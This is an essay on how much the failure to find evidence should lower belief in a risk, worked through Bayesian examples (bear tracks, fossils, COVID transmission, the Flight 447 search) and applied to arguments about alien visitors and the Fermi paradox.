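# Absence of Evidence in Reasoning about Speculative Risks

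## Two meanings of "no evidence"

People say there is "no evidence" for something both when nobody has looked and when somebody has looked hard and found nothing. Those who warn of a danger that has never yet happened are often told that there is no evidence for it, and they often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Both claims appear in arguments about whether aliens have visited Earth and in arguments about the catastrophe that some people fear advanced AI could cause. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Some sceptics treat the two worries as equally idle because nobody has produced a piece of an alien craft and no AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends partly on which meaning of "no evidence" applies in each case.

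Absence of evidence means having no observation that favours a hypothesis, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Evidence of absence is an observation that makes it less likely that something exists or will happen. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a warning against mistaking the first for the second.

### Where the slogan came from

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" began in a dispute among British geologists in the 1890s over whether glaciers had carried erratics, boulders that do not match the rock around them. Henry Howorth doubted that they had. He proposed in 1894 that Danish pirates had brought some of England's foreign boulders as anchors for their ships, and he asked where the terminal moraine was, the bank of sediment that piles up at a glacier's front edge. Thomas Sheppard replied in *The Glacialists' Magazine* in December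 1895 that there could have been an ice sheet even if no moraine existed, and he credited the saying to the Scottish geologist Dugald Bell. Matt Brewer, in *Ancient plates and pirate anchors*, calls this the first known use of the full phrase and has not found it in print under Bell's own name.

Similar versions are a little older. O'Toole (2014), in *Completing "absence of evidence..."*, found a line in the *Live Stock Journal* of 1891 in which a Mr Fowler is reminded of "the distinction between absence of evidence and evidence of absence". In April 1895 the geologist William Sollas read a paper that used the same two phrases against colleagues who held that no process could lift stones from a glacier's floor into the ice.

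Bell did not follow the rule that Sheppard credited to him. In 1897 he used missing evidence to attack the theory that the sea had once submerged Scotland. A sea at that height, he wrote, would have cut cliffs, formed beaches and left marine fossils in "innumerable localities all over the country". Bell concluded from the absence of these traces that the sea had not been there. Brewer finds this ironic but not confused, since Bell was relying on the absence of the extensive evidence a great flood ought to have left, a much larger gap than one missing moraine.

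The phrase passed from geology to astronomy. A 1971 NASA study on detecting extraterrestrial life placed it at the head of a chapter and credited the astronomer Martin Rees. Carl Sagan then included it in a list of bad arguments in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995; passage reprinted in The Marginalian, 2014), where he used it to criticize the appeal to ignorance, the belief that whatever nobody has proved false must be true, and the reverse. In his first example, a believer reasons that UFOs exist because nobody has compelling evidence that they are *not* visiting Earth. In his second, someone decides that humans are central to the universe because no other world is known to have Earth's moral advancement. Sagan used the phrase against both arguments, although on its own it sounds like support for the believer.

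Sagan thought a search could teach us something even if it found nothing. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Sagan, 1982), a petition in *Science* with 68 other signatories, asked for a radio search more than a million times as thorough as all earlier ones together. Sagan wrote that the results would have profound implications "whether positive or negative".

### Nobody looked, or nobody found

Scott Alexander (2021), in *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, complained that science writers use the phrase for two opposite messages. Sometimes they mean that a claim is plausible, even very likely, but nobody has checked it. In early 2020, there was "no evidence" in this sense that the coronavirus could be airborne. At other times they mean that the claim is false, as when journalists wrote that there was "no evidence" that vaccines cause miscarriage. Readers who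 were misled by the headlines about airborne spread have little reason to find the ones about vaccines reassuring.

"No evidence" is also ambiguous in medicine. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (EBM is evidence-based medicine), Braithwaite (2020) counted 3,055 appearances of "there is no evidence to suggest" in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. He pointed out that, taken strictly, there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces deaths, since nobody has run the trial. A doctor who uses the phrase may mean that a treatment has been shown to be useless, that the research is inconclusive, or that the decision is close because some patients gain and others lose. The US Preventive Services Task Force has a separate grade for each. A patient who hears "no evidence" cannot tell which one applies, and may go without a treatment because they believe it failed,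 when nobody has properly tested it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. Alexander gives three awkward cases. No trial shows that parachutes help people who jump out of planes. Hundreds of people report that aliens abducted them, which would be a great deal of evidence in a courtroom, yet most scientists would say there is none. Probably nobody ever examined Henry VIII for a spleen, but nobody doubts that he had one. Alexander suggests that writers say "no evidence either way" when a question really is unexamined. That is an improvement, but it would still be odd to say about Henry's spleen, because everything known about human bodies already settles the question.

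The early statements about the coronavirus are the usual example of "no evidence" going wrong, but the record is more complicated than the usual account. In its first outbreak notice, published on 5 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) relied on the Chinese investigation team and reported "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission" while 121 close contacts of the patients were still under observation. In its next notice, *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), dated 12 January, WHO reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" and, further down, no clear evidence that the virus "passes easily from person to person", a much weaker denial. By then health workers had followed up 763 close contacts and found no infections beyond the 41 confirmed cases.

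In a well-known tweet on 14 January 2020, WHO said that China's early inquiries had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" (WHO, 2020). The same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, who headed WHO's unit for emerging diseases, told reporters that investigations were still under way and that "it is certainly possible that there is limited human to human transmission" (UNOG, *New Coronavirus China*, 2020). A day later, Wuhan's health officials also said they could not rule it out (Sixth Tone, *Coronavirus*, 2020).

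WHO's regional office then announced evidence of limited person-to-person transmission on 19 January, and the Chinese authorities acknowledged such transmission the next day. By 23 January, WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) said, "Human-to-human transmission is occurring".

People had checked the claim in this headline, with 763 contacts on their list, although Alexander groups it with claims that nobody had checked. Their search was poor, and much of the public treated its result as if the search had been good.

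### Tracks in the snow

Probability lets us state the difference between good and poor searches exactly. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) asks whether a bear has been by a cabin in the snow. He gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative.

Suppose that before going outside you think there is a one in five chance that a bear came in the night. That is your prior, the probability you give to a hypothesis before taking an observation into account. You walk round the cabin and see no tracks. The probability you give to the bear afterwards is your posterior. Bayes' theorem links the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, the chance for a thing set against the chance against it:

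posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One chance in five is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of your observation if a bear came, divided by its probability if none did. Suppose the snow is fresh and you look carefully, so that if a bear came, you would have a 90% chance of spotting its tracks. This is your search's detection probability. The chance of seeing no tracks is then 10% if a bear came and nearly 100% if none did, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.1. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 40, or a posterior probability of about 2.4%.

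Now suppose the snow has half melted, and you would have had only a 10% chance of spotting the tracks. You would report "no tracks", just as you would on the other morning, but the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and your posterior is still a little over 18%.

If you stay in bed, the ratio is 1, and having no evidence of a bear should not change your estimate of whether one came, because you would have none either way. Stephens makes the same point about medicines. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of any on record is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe. In a stranger case, he supposes that you share the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. However carefully you search, clean snow is not evidence that no bear came, because you would see clean snow either way.

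When someone has made a real search, though, the slogan is false. If finding tracks would make a bear more probable, then looking properly and finding none must make it less probable, if only slightly. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the slogan in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. On Stephens's account, if suspicious buildings would have been evidence for the weapons, then searching and finding none had to be some evidence against them. Stephens notes that his argument gives only the direction of the change, not its size, and that other evidence may outweigh it.

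The slogan is still useful in medicine for a better reason, which is that many researchers read a null result, a search that found nothing, as proof that there was nothing to find. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it as the title of a 1995 paper. A study's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of an assumed size. *Replication of null results* explains that a study with 80% power will miss such an effect 20% of the time, and one with less power will miss it more often. Someone who reports a null result without the study's power leaves out the number that readers need most.

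In these terms, WHO's two statements of 14 January no longer seem contradictory. The tweet reported the result of a search. Van Kerkhove gave something closer to a posterior, and she started from a high prior because this was a coronavirus, and she pointed to its many similarities to SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. A weak null result could not lower that probability much.

There was reason at the time to think the search was weak. WHO's own risk assessment that day listed undetected mild or asymptomatic cases among the things still to investigate. A later estimate also suggests that the search missed cases. On 23 January the emergency committee saw a preliminary estimate that each infected person passed the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others. At that rate the 41 known patients would, unchecked, have infected about 57 to 103 people. Some of those people may already have been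 among the 41, and isolation in hospital would have prevented other infections, but the follow-up found nobody, so it very probably missed some. People abroad also had to rely on what they were told. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in the information China shared early on, and attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who spoke publicly about the epidemic.

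### What makes a risk speculative

Past encounters with bears and coronaviruses provide a prior, which makes those risks easier to estimate in one respect. A speculative risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never happened, so its probability rests mainly on argument and indirect evidence. If only recorded cases count as evidence, then there is "no evidence" for any speculative risk, and the phrase doesn't help distinguish well-founded risks from unfounded ones.

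It also matters which claim the evidence is missing for. You would check "there is a bear outside", "a bear will come this winter" and "a bear that came would break in and hurt someone" in different ways. For the first, you would look for tracks. Stephens built his model for claims of this sort, that something exists or has happened. A bear that will come in February has left no tracks yet, so the most you can look for now is a precursor, an earlier and weaker sign such as bears moving into the next valley. Not finding one counts against the visit only if you would have expected to see it by now. For the break-in, you would examine the door, which may be flimsy whether or not a bear ever comes.

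The argument over alien visitors is mostly about whether they are here or have been here. Arguments over AI mix three claims. Someone who says there is no evidence of danger from advanced AI may mean that no such AI exists, that none will arrive soon, or that it would do no great harm if it did. Good evidence that it will not arrive, or that it would not be harmful, would lower the risk. But a lack of evidence on one of these points does not settle the others, and the absence of an AI-caused catastrophe so far is evidence against the danger only to the extent that the AI built to date could have caused one.

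## How much a failed search should change a belief

The answers differed between the two mornings with the bear because you had a 90% chance of spotting tracks on one and a 10% chance on the other. People who argue from missing evidence rarely state that chance. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1995) defended some of these arguments as reasonable and rejected others as fallacies. In his analysis, a good one depends on the usually unstated premise that "if it were true, I would have evidence of it".

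Someone at an open window who has no evidence of rain can conclude that it is not raining, because they would see or hear rain if there were any. They also have no evidence of a storm on Jupiter, but they can conclude nothing from that. Walton's premise is false here, because the view from the window would be the same with or without a storm.

The premise that a search would have found any evidence that existed is safest when the record is complete. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) repeats Walton's example of the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle. If the timetable does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because the timetable lists every stop. In the paper's own example, you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. Her answer is worthless if nobody has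 replied yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, your confidence should rise with the number of replies.

People seem to reason this way without training. Hahn and her colleagues had 72 undergraduates rate arguments about a timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. The students found a missing entry less convincing than an explicit statement, but the difference varied with the kind of record. They gave 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say otherwise.

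### The formula for a null result

Most searches are like the picnic. Write *p* for the prior and *d* for the detection probability, and assume for the moment that there are no false alarms, so that nobody ever finds bear tracks when no bear came. You can then find nothing in two ways. Either a bear came and you missed its tracks, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or no bear came, which has probability 1 − *p*. The posterior is the first of these as a share of the two together:

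posterior = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

A null result lowers a prior of 10% to about 1.1% if the detection probability is 0.9, to 5.3% if it is 0.5, and only to 9.9% if it is 0.01. For example, if bears visited 100 of 1,000 cabins, careful searchers with a 90% chance of success would find tracks at 90 cabins. They would find no tracks at the other 910, ten of which a bear had visited. Careless searchers with a 1% chance of success would find tracks at one cabin and none at the other 999, 99 of which a bear had visited.

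If the prior is high enough, a belief can remain plausible even after a good search finds nothing. Someone who began 90% sure of the bear would still be 47% sure after the careful search.

False alarms weaken a null result a little. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) instead of 1 − *d*. With a prior of 10%, a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of 0.2, the posterior is 1.4% instead of 1.1%. If you were as likely to "find" tracks without a bear as with one, the ratio would be 1 and the search would be useless.

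False alarms also affect whether a positive or a negative result deserves more trust. Hahn and colleagues analyse this for drug toxicity tests. Suppose a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and passes 95% of harmless ones. If a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic before the test, a positive result makes it 93% likely to be toxic, while a negative one makes it only 76% likely to be safe. This fits the common feeling that finding something is worth more than finding nothing. But if only one drug in ten is toxic, the order reverses. A positive result makes the drug 61% likely to be toxic, and a negative one makes it 97% likely to be safe. The negative result is more conclusive here mostly because the drug was probably safe anyway.

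### Conditions that can fail

Stephens makes three assumptions in his proof that a failed search must count against a hypothesis. The first is that the searcher is uncertain about the hypothesis beforehand. If the prior probability is exactly 1, the formula gives a posterior probability of 1 after any failed search that could have missed the evidence, so someone who is certain there is a bear nearby will remain certain after finding no tracks in the snow.

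His second assumption, which he calls genuine evidence, is that the sign is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This fails when nobody looks, or when the method could not have caught what it was meant to find, as with the astronomer Arthur Eddington's fishing net, whose mesh lets every small fish through. The third assumption is that the reasoner uses everything they know, including what they know about the search.

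Stephens mentions the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog stays quiet during a crime. Holmes infers that the culprit was not a stranger, because the dog would have barked at one. If he had learned that somebody drugged the dog that afternoon for unrelated reasons, he could have inferred nothing from its silence, because it would have been quiet whoever came. If instead the dog barked at foxes every night and local burglars fed drugged meat to dogs, a quiet night would be evidence *for* a burglar.

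### Fossils and the size of the effect

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out how large the effect is when evidence can go missing at more than one stage. His example is whether two living species share an ancestor. If they do, and if evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them must once have lived. The common ancestor is the source, the intermediates are the trace it left, and a fossil someone finds is the observation.

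Sober's model has two parameters. The first, *q*, is the probability that intermediates existed by coincidence if the species have separate ancestors. The second, *a*, is the probability that somebody finds a fossil of an intermediate if intermediates existed, whichever hypothesis is true. The chance of a find is therefore *a* under common ancestry and *qa* under separate ancestry.

A find favours common ancestry by the ratio *a*/*qa*, which is 1/*q*. The *a* cancels, so it doesn't matter how rare fossils are. For a null result nothing cancels, and it favours separate ancestry by

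(1 − *qa*) / (1 − *a*)

Sober compared two sets of numbers to show how much this matters. In both, *q* is one ninth.

| | Chance of a find, common ancestry | Chance of a find, separate ancestry | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich fossil record | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 for common ancestry | 9 for separate ancestry |
| Poor fossil record | 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 for common ancestry | about 1.008 for separate ancestry |

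Someone who began with even odds would be 90% confident of common ancestry after a find in either row. After a null result, their confidence would drop to 10% in the first row and 49.8% in the second. Sober concluded that the slogan is strictly false but close to true in cases like the second, where the evidence of absence is so weak that people lose little by ignoring it.

That is fair for one expedition, but small ratios multiply. About 270 independent expeditions that each found nothing would together favour separate ancestry by a factor of 9.

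### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Doctors accumulate null results in a similar way when they use a new procedure many times without an accident. They know accidents are possible and want to know how common they could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula called the rule of three to surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

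The derivation is short. If the risk in each case is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The rule looks for the largest risk that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, so it sets

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

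The derivation shows that any risk above 3% would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3%, because assigning a probability to the risk itself requires a prior. Statisticians sometimes use a "noninformative" prior, meant to favour no answer in particular, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice. After 100 clean cases, a prior that spreads belief evenly over every possible risk gives an average estimate of about 1%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.5%. The article recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative", which means putting what you know about the procedure into the prior.

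Quigley and colleagues also think the upper limit is too pessimistic for comparing treatments, and they propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ended in an avoidable death, and a hospital that changed its methods then had none in 50 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the hospital's risk at 6%. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. That inference seems too generous, because a hospital whose risk had stayed at 1% would still have no avoidable deaths in 50 patients about 61% of the time.

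### A search that failed for a hidden reason

The rule of three and the 270 expeditions both depend on the searches being independent. If many searches share a fault, their failures together may provide little more evidence than a single failure. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Investigators worked out that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the last reported position. Crews on two ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and spring 2010 also failed, although oceanographers had drawn a rectangle for the second that they called a 95% confidence zone.

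The French investigators then asked a team of search analysts to combine all the evidence. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The analysts scattered 75,000 points over a map, more thickly where the wreck was more likely to be, and gave each the same weight. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This is the null-result formula with 75,000 hypotheses instead of two, and it moves probability away from well-searched places.

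The hard part was estimating how well the ships had searched. The team assumed that the ships' sensors had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. They went no higher because manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Records of other crashes suggested that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons sat so close together that they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The team gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which produced an estimate of 77%.

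They still doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming that both had failed. In April 2011, a new expedition found the wreck after one week of searching. It lay in a high-probability area of the second map, in water that the listening ships had thoroughly covered in 2009. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

The 77% was a reasonable estimate. On the team's own figures, there was about a 16% chance that neither beacon was working, and events that likely happen fairly often. The mistake was in how the team accounted for that chance. Stone (2014) wrote in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better than two separate maps. A failed search should lower confidence both that the object is there and that the search could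 have found it. Suppose, for illustration, that the wreck had an even chance of lying where the ships listened. Hearing nothing would lower that chance to 19% and raise the chance that both beacons were dead from 16% to 26%.

The team did reason this way about an earlier failure. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed so unlikely that the analysts assigned a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

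### Who sets the detection probability

That 70% was a judgement, as were many of the other figures. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008), a reply to Sober, bases an objection on the need for such judgements. Strevens accepts the proof that a failed search must count against a hypothesis to some degree. But he calls evidence objective only to the extent that investigators agree on the likelihoods, and he thinks a null result usually falls short of that standard.

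In Sober's model, people who disagree about how often animals turn into fossils can still agree on what a find means, because *a* cancels. To interpret a null result, they have to agree on *a*, which depends on where the intermediates lived, what ate them, how their bones might have survived and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Experts will differ on all of these. They would agree that finding nothing is evidence against the intermediates having existed, but could not agree on whether the intermediates probably never existed or nobody has looked nearly hard enough. Strevens therefore reads the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *scientific* evidence of absence.

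On this reading, a failed search would count scientifically against a thing's existence only if the searchers had looked everywhere. Strevens offers this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean and admits that the view may "go a little too far".

A failed search can still change a belief when experts disagree about how likely the search was to succeed, because their disagreement usually has limits. If they put the detection probability between 0.5 and 0.9, a prior of 10% should fall to between 1.1% and 5.3%, so they all agree that it should drop by almost half or more. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 0.9, the failed search settles very little, and Strevens is right about that case. People can also narrow the range by testing what the search can detect. The sonar teams in the Atlantic picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor, which was good reason to think they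 would have noticed a field of wreckage.

Stone defends subjective estimates more directly, arguing that nobody could reasonably have mapped the crash without them, even with data from nine similar accidents. An investigator who refused to estimate the beacons' reliability would still have had to decide whether to search the same water again.

### Vague hypotheses

Strevens's objection is harder to answer when the hypothesis is vague. The detection probability is then an average over the specific things the hypothesis could mean, weighted by how likely each is. "Something visited the cabin last night" could mean a bear, whose tracks you would spot 90% of the time, or an owl, which you would detect 1% of the time. You might give each a 10% chance and think there is an 80% chance that nothing came.

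If you look and find nothing, the probability of a bear falls to 1.1%, and the probability of an owl rises slightly to 10.9%. The probability that "something" visited drops only from 20% to 12%, so someone who believed this can feel that the search hardly changed their view. But about nine tenths of the remaining probability is for an owl, which will not break down the door. Anyone who argued for a stronger door because "something visited" has lost most of their case.

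Someone can protect almost any hypothesis by switching to a version that predicts no signs, but that version needs its own prior, and its defender has to show that it is still dangerous. When nobody can list the versions or say how likely each one is, the probability that the search would detect a real risk is little more than a guess, and so is the size of the change in belief. The best remedy is to state before the search which version is being tested and what signs it should leave.

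### Missing rocks and the Pragmatic View

Brewer accepts most of this account, which he calls the Probabilistic View, but in 2025 he argued that it leaves out something geologists do. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics, the movement of the slabs that make up Earth's surface, began. Some of the best evidence comes from rocks that many geologists think form only when plates collide or slide under one another, such as blueschist and ophiolites (pieces of ocean floor pushed up onto land). These rocks appear in the geological record only from the last billion years or so, and the geologist Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate tectonics is no older than that.

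Evidence from so long ago is hard to find whether or not the plates were moving, so on the Probabilistic View its absence should count for little. Brewer thinks geologists should treat it as evidence of absence anyway, because this gives them a framework for further research. Brewer calls this the Pragmatic View. Once Stern treats the missing rocks as evidence, he has to ask whether erosion would have destroyed them, and his opponents have to explain why they are missing. Some have suggested that erosion removed the blueschist, others that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, and others that early plate movements did not make blueschist at all. Geologists can study each suggestion.

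Brewer has a good point about where detection probabilities come from. Geologists had to estimate how well blueschist survives, and they might never have tried if everybody had repeated the slogan and moved on. But a reason to investigate a hypothesis is different from a reason to believe it. A geologist can spend a year assuming that early plates stood still, to see where the idea leads, while giving it a 30% chance of being true. Brewer answers that Bayesians also define belief by how someone is prepared to act. But they mean the odds at which a person would bet, and someone can explore an idea they would bet against.

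Stern's own arguments also fit the Probabilistic View better than Brewer allows. Stern points out that erosion should affect different kinds of rock differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together, so erosion probably did not wipe out the record. He adds that other signs of plate movement survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. If traces survive from before and after the gap, he reasons, they should have survived from the gap too. Both are arguments that *a* is higher than it looks, meaning that geologists would probably have found the rocks if they had ever formed. A writer in Elements, a geoscience magazine, similarly describes such arguments as being about missing evidence that should be present and observable. Stern's critics can object that some catastrophe unique to the gap destroyed the rocks. If they found signs of one, *a* would fall, and the missing blueschist would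 count for much less.

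## What the lack of evidence for alien visitors shows

"There are aliens" is as vague as "something visited the cabin". It could mean that alien craft are flying around Earth today, that a small or long-dead probe lies somewhere in the Solar System, that another civilisation lives elsewhere in the Galaxy, or that there is life beyond Earth, perhaps only microbes. Nobody has confirmed any of these, but people have searched much harder for some than for others, so the lack of evidence should lower belief in each possibility by a very different amount.

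### Craft over Earth

If aliens had settled here openly or parked large ships over cities, we would almost certainly know, so the lack of evidence very nearly rules out visits of this kind. Small craft that appear for a few minutes and leave are harder to exclude, and most claims of alien visits are about those.

In June 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence examined 144 reports of such sightings from government sources and could explain only one with high confidence, as a large deflating balloon. It had too little data to explain most of the others. In March 2024 the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office published a history of official investigations since 1945. The office found no evidence that any of them had confirmed a sighting as extraterrestrial technology.

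The unexplained reports are weak evidence for or against alien visits. A blurred shape on a pilot's display will usually stay unexplained whether it was a balloon or a spacecraft, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Satellites provide only limited evidence about whether alien craft visit Earth. *Why We Can’t Rule Out Alien Spaceships in Earth’s Atmosphere (Yet)*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, quotes an independent study that NASA commissioned in 2022. NASA's Earth-observing satellites typically cannot make out objects as small as the supposed craft. Commercial satellites can, but at any given moment they leave most of the planet uncovered at that level of detail. The article compares ruling out alien craft to declaring the ocean empty after finding no fish in a bucket of seawater. That comparison suits rare visitors better than frequent ones. Pilots, radar operators and people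 with phones watch the sky all the time, so if craft came every day, someone should have made a clear recording by now.

### Small or old machines in the Solar System

A probe sitting on an asteroid would be much easier to miss. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how confident we can be that no such probe is there. They assumed an unpiloted probe 1 to 10 metres across, not deliberately hidden. A search that cannot resolve objects of that size will miss it. For a search that can, they set the detection probability equal to the share of the region covered and applied the same null-result formula as for the bear.

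They began with even odds that a given region holds a probe. The last column below repeats the calculation with an illustrative prior of 1%.

| Region | Share searched finely enough | Chance of a probe, starting from 50% | Chance of a probe, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70% to 100% | 0% to 23% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at least 33% | at least 0.5% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at least 47% | at least 0.9% |
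| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt and similar regions | at most 0.1% | almost 50% | almost 1% |

Even these shares are overestimates. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed parts of the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, but Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a 10-metre probe would look like a boulder of the same size in its pictures. They suggest also checking for odd temperatures or minerals, but a dead probe would give off no unusual heat, so it would be harder to find than a working one. A probe, if found, might not have come from another star. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) raises the possibility that an earlier species in the Solar System, perhaps on Earth, made such machines.

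Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu conclude that there is almost no confidence that the Solar System is free of alien probes. The searches leave open the possibility of probes, but the 50% is only a starting assumption, and it cannot hold for every region. If ten independent regions each had a 50% chance of holding a probe, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%. The table is better read as showing how little the searches have changed anyone's prior. Someone who started with a one-in-a-million probability of a probe in the asteroid belt should still have about the same probability.

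### From an empty Earth to an empty Galaxy

Some scientists have drawn conclusions about the whole Galaxy, which we have searched poorly, from the absence of aliens on Earth, which we have searched well. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) began with what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. His second premise was that any other civilisation in the Galaxy would eventually have developed space travel and colonised it, much as humans colonised Earth. He concluded that the Galaxy has no other civilisations. To defend the second premise, he sorted all other explanations of Fact A into four groups and tried to rule them out.

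The first is that interstellar travel is not feasible. Hart replied that a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the star Sirius in 88 years. Frozen or very long-lived travellers could survive that, or several generations could live aboard. He also calculated that bringing a ship of mass *M* to that speed takes about 0.005*Mc*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen releases about 0.007*Fc*². If the engine uses a third of that, *F* is 2.14*M*, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship. Carrying enough fuel to stop multiplies this by 3.14 again. The ship therefore sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considered modest.

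Aliens might also have chosen not to come. Hart imagined a civilisation near the star Vega that was too absorbed in spiritual contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC. That would explain the lack of visitors today only if its descendants felt the same way in every later millennium, and every other civilisation in the Galaxy did too.

Hart doubted that aliens are absent because they haven't had time to reach us. If colonies send out colonies of their own, and the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they pause between voyages. The Galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old. The first spacefarers could still be on their way only if they had set out within the last 2 million years, which Hart thought too great a coincidence.

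Finally, aliens may have visited Earth and left. Anyone who proposes this has to explain why none of them stayed and why no others have come to stay since. Hart argued that an explanation that covered even 90% of civilisations would not be enough.

He is right if there are many civilisations. Suppose there are 10,000, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of settling Earth. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. With ten civilisations, that chance is 99%. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against a Galaxy with many civilisations but hardly any evidence against one with few.

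But these figures depend on the civilisations being independent, and they may share an obstacle, as the two beacons on Flight 447 did. If nobody can settle other stars, every civilisation will stay at home, whether there are ten or 10,000. For someone who gives that a 20% chance, Fact A is evidence of at most 5 to 1 against even the most crowded Galaxy. So the argument depends heavily on Hart's claim that travel is feasible, probably more than on his claims about alien motives.

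People usually call this argument the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters from the three surviving lunch companions. One of them, Herbert York, recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough. None of the three recalled him doubting that aliens exist. Gray adds that the argument depends on Earth being among the colonised worlds and on the colonies lasting for millions of years, and that nobody has shown either.

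In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) similarly object that being able to reach a place quickly does not mean settling it permanently. For decades, humans have been able to fly across the planet within days, yet most spots on Earth show no obvious sign of them.

### Tipler's machines

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument by replacing the colonists with self-copying machines. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, restated it. He opens with the slogan about absence of evidence, which he says Martin Rees is fond of, and asks how anyone could disagree. But for aliens, he says, there is an undeniable fact to reason from, which is that "they aren't here". His argument then runs as follows:

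1. Within about a century, humans should have computers with human-level intelligence that can also copy themselves.
2. A rocket no better than today's could carry such a machine to the nearest star in 40,000 years.
3. There it could build copies of itself from asteroids and send them on. Every star system in the Galaxy would have a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million at a tenth of the speed of light.
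4. The whole project costs only as much as the first probe, and almost any motive, such as curiosity or a wish for company, would be reason enough to launch it.
5. A species that wants to survive must leave its planet before its star dies, and most stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so others have had plenty of time.

Since no probe is here, Tipler concludes that there is no other intelligent life in our Galaxy or the small group of galaxies around it.

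Self-replicating probes strengthen the argument in one way, because a single launch by one civilisation would be enough to spread them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the probes keep spreading despite breakdowns as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail.

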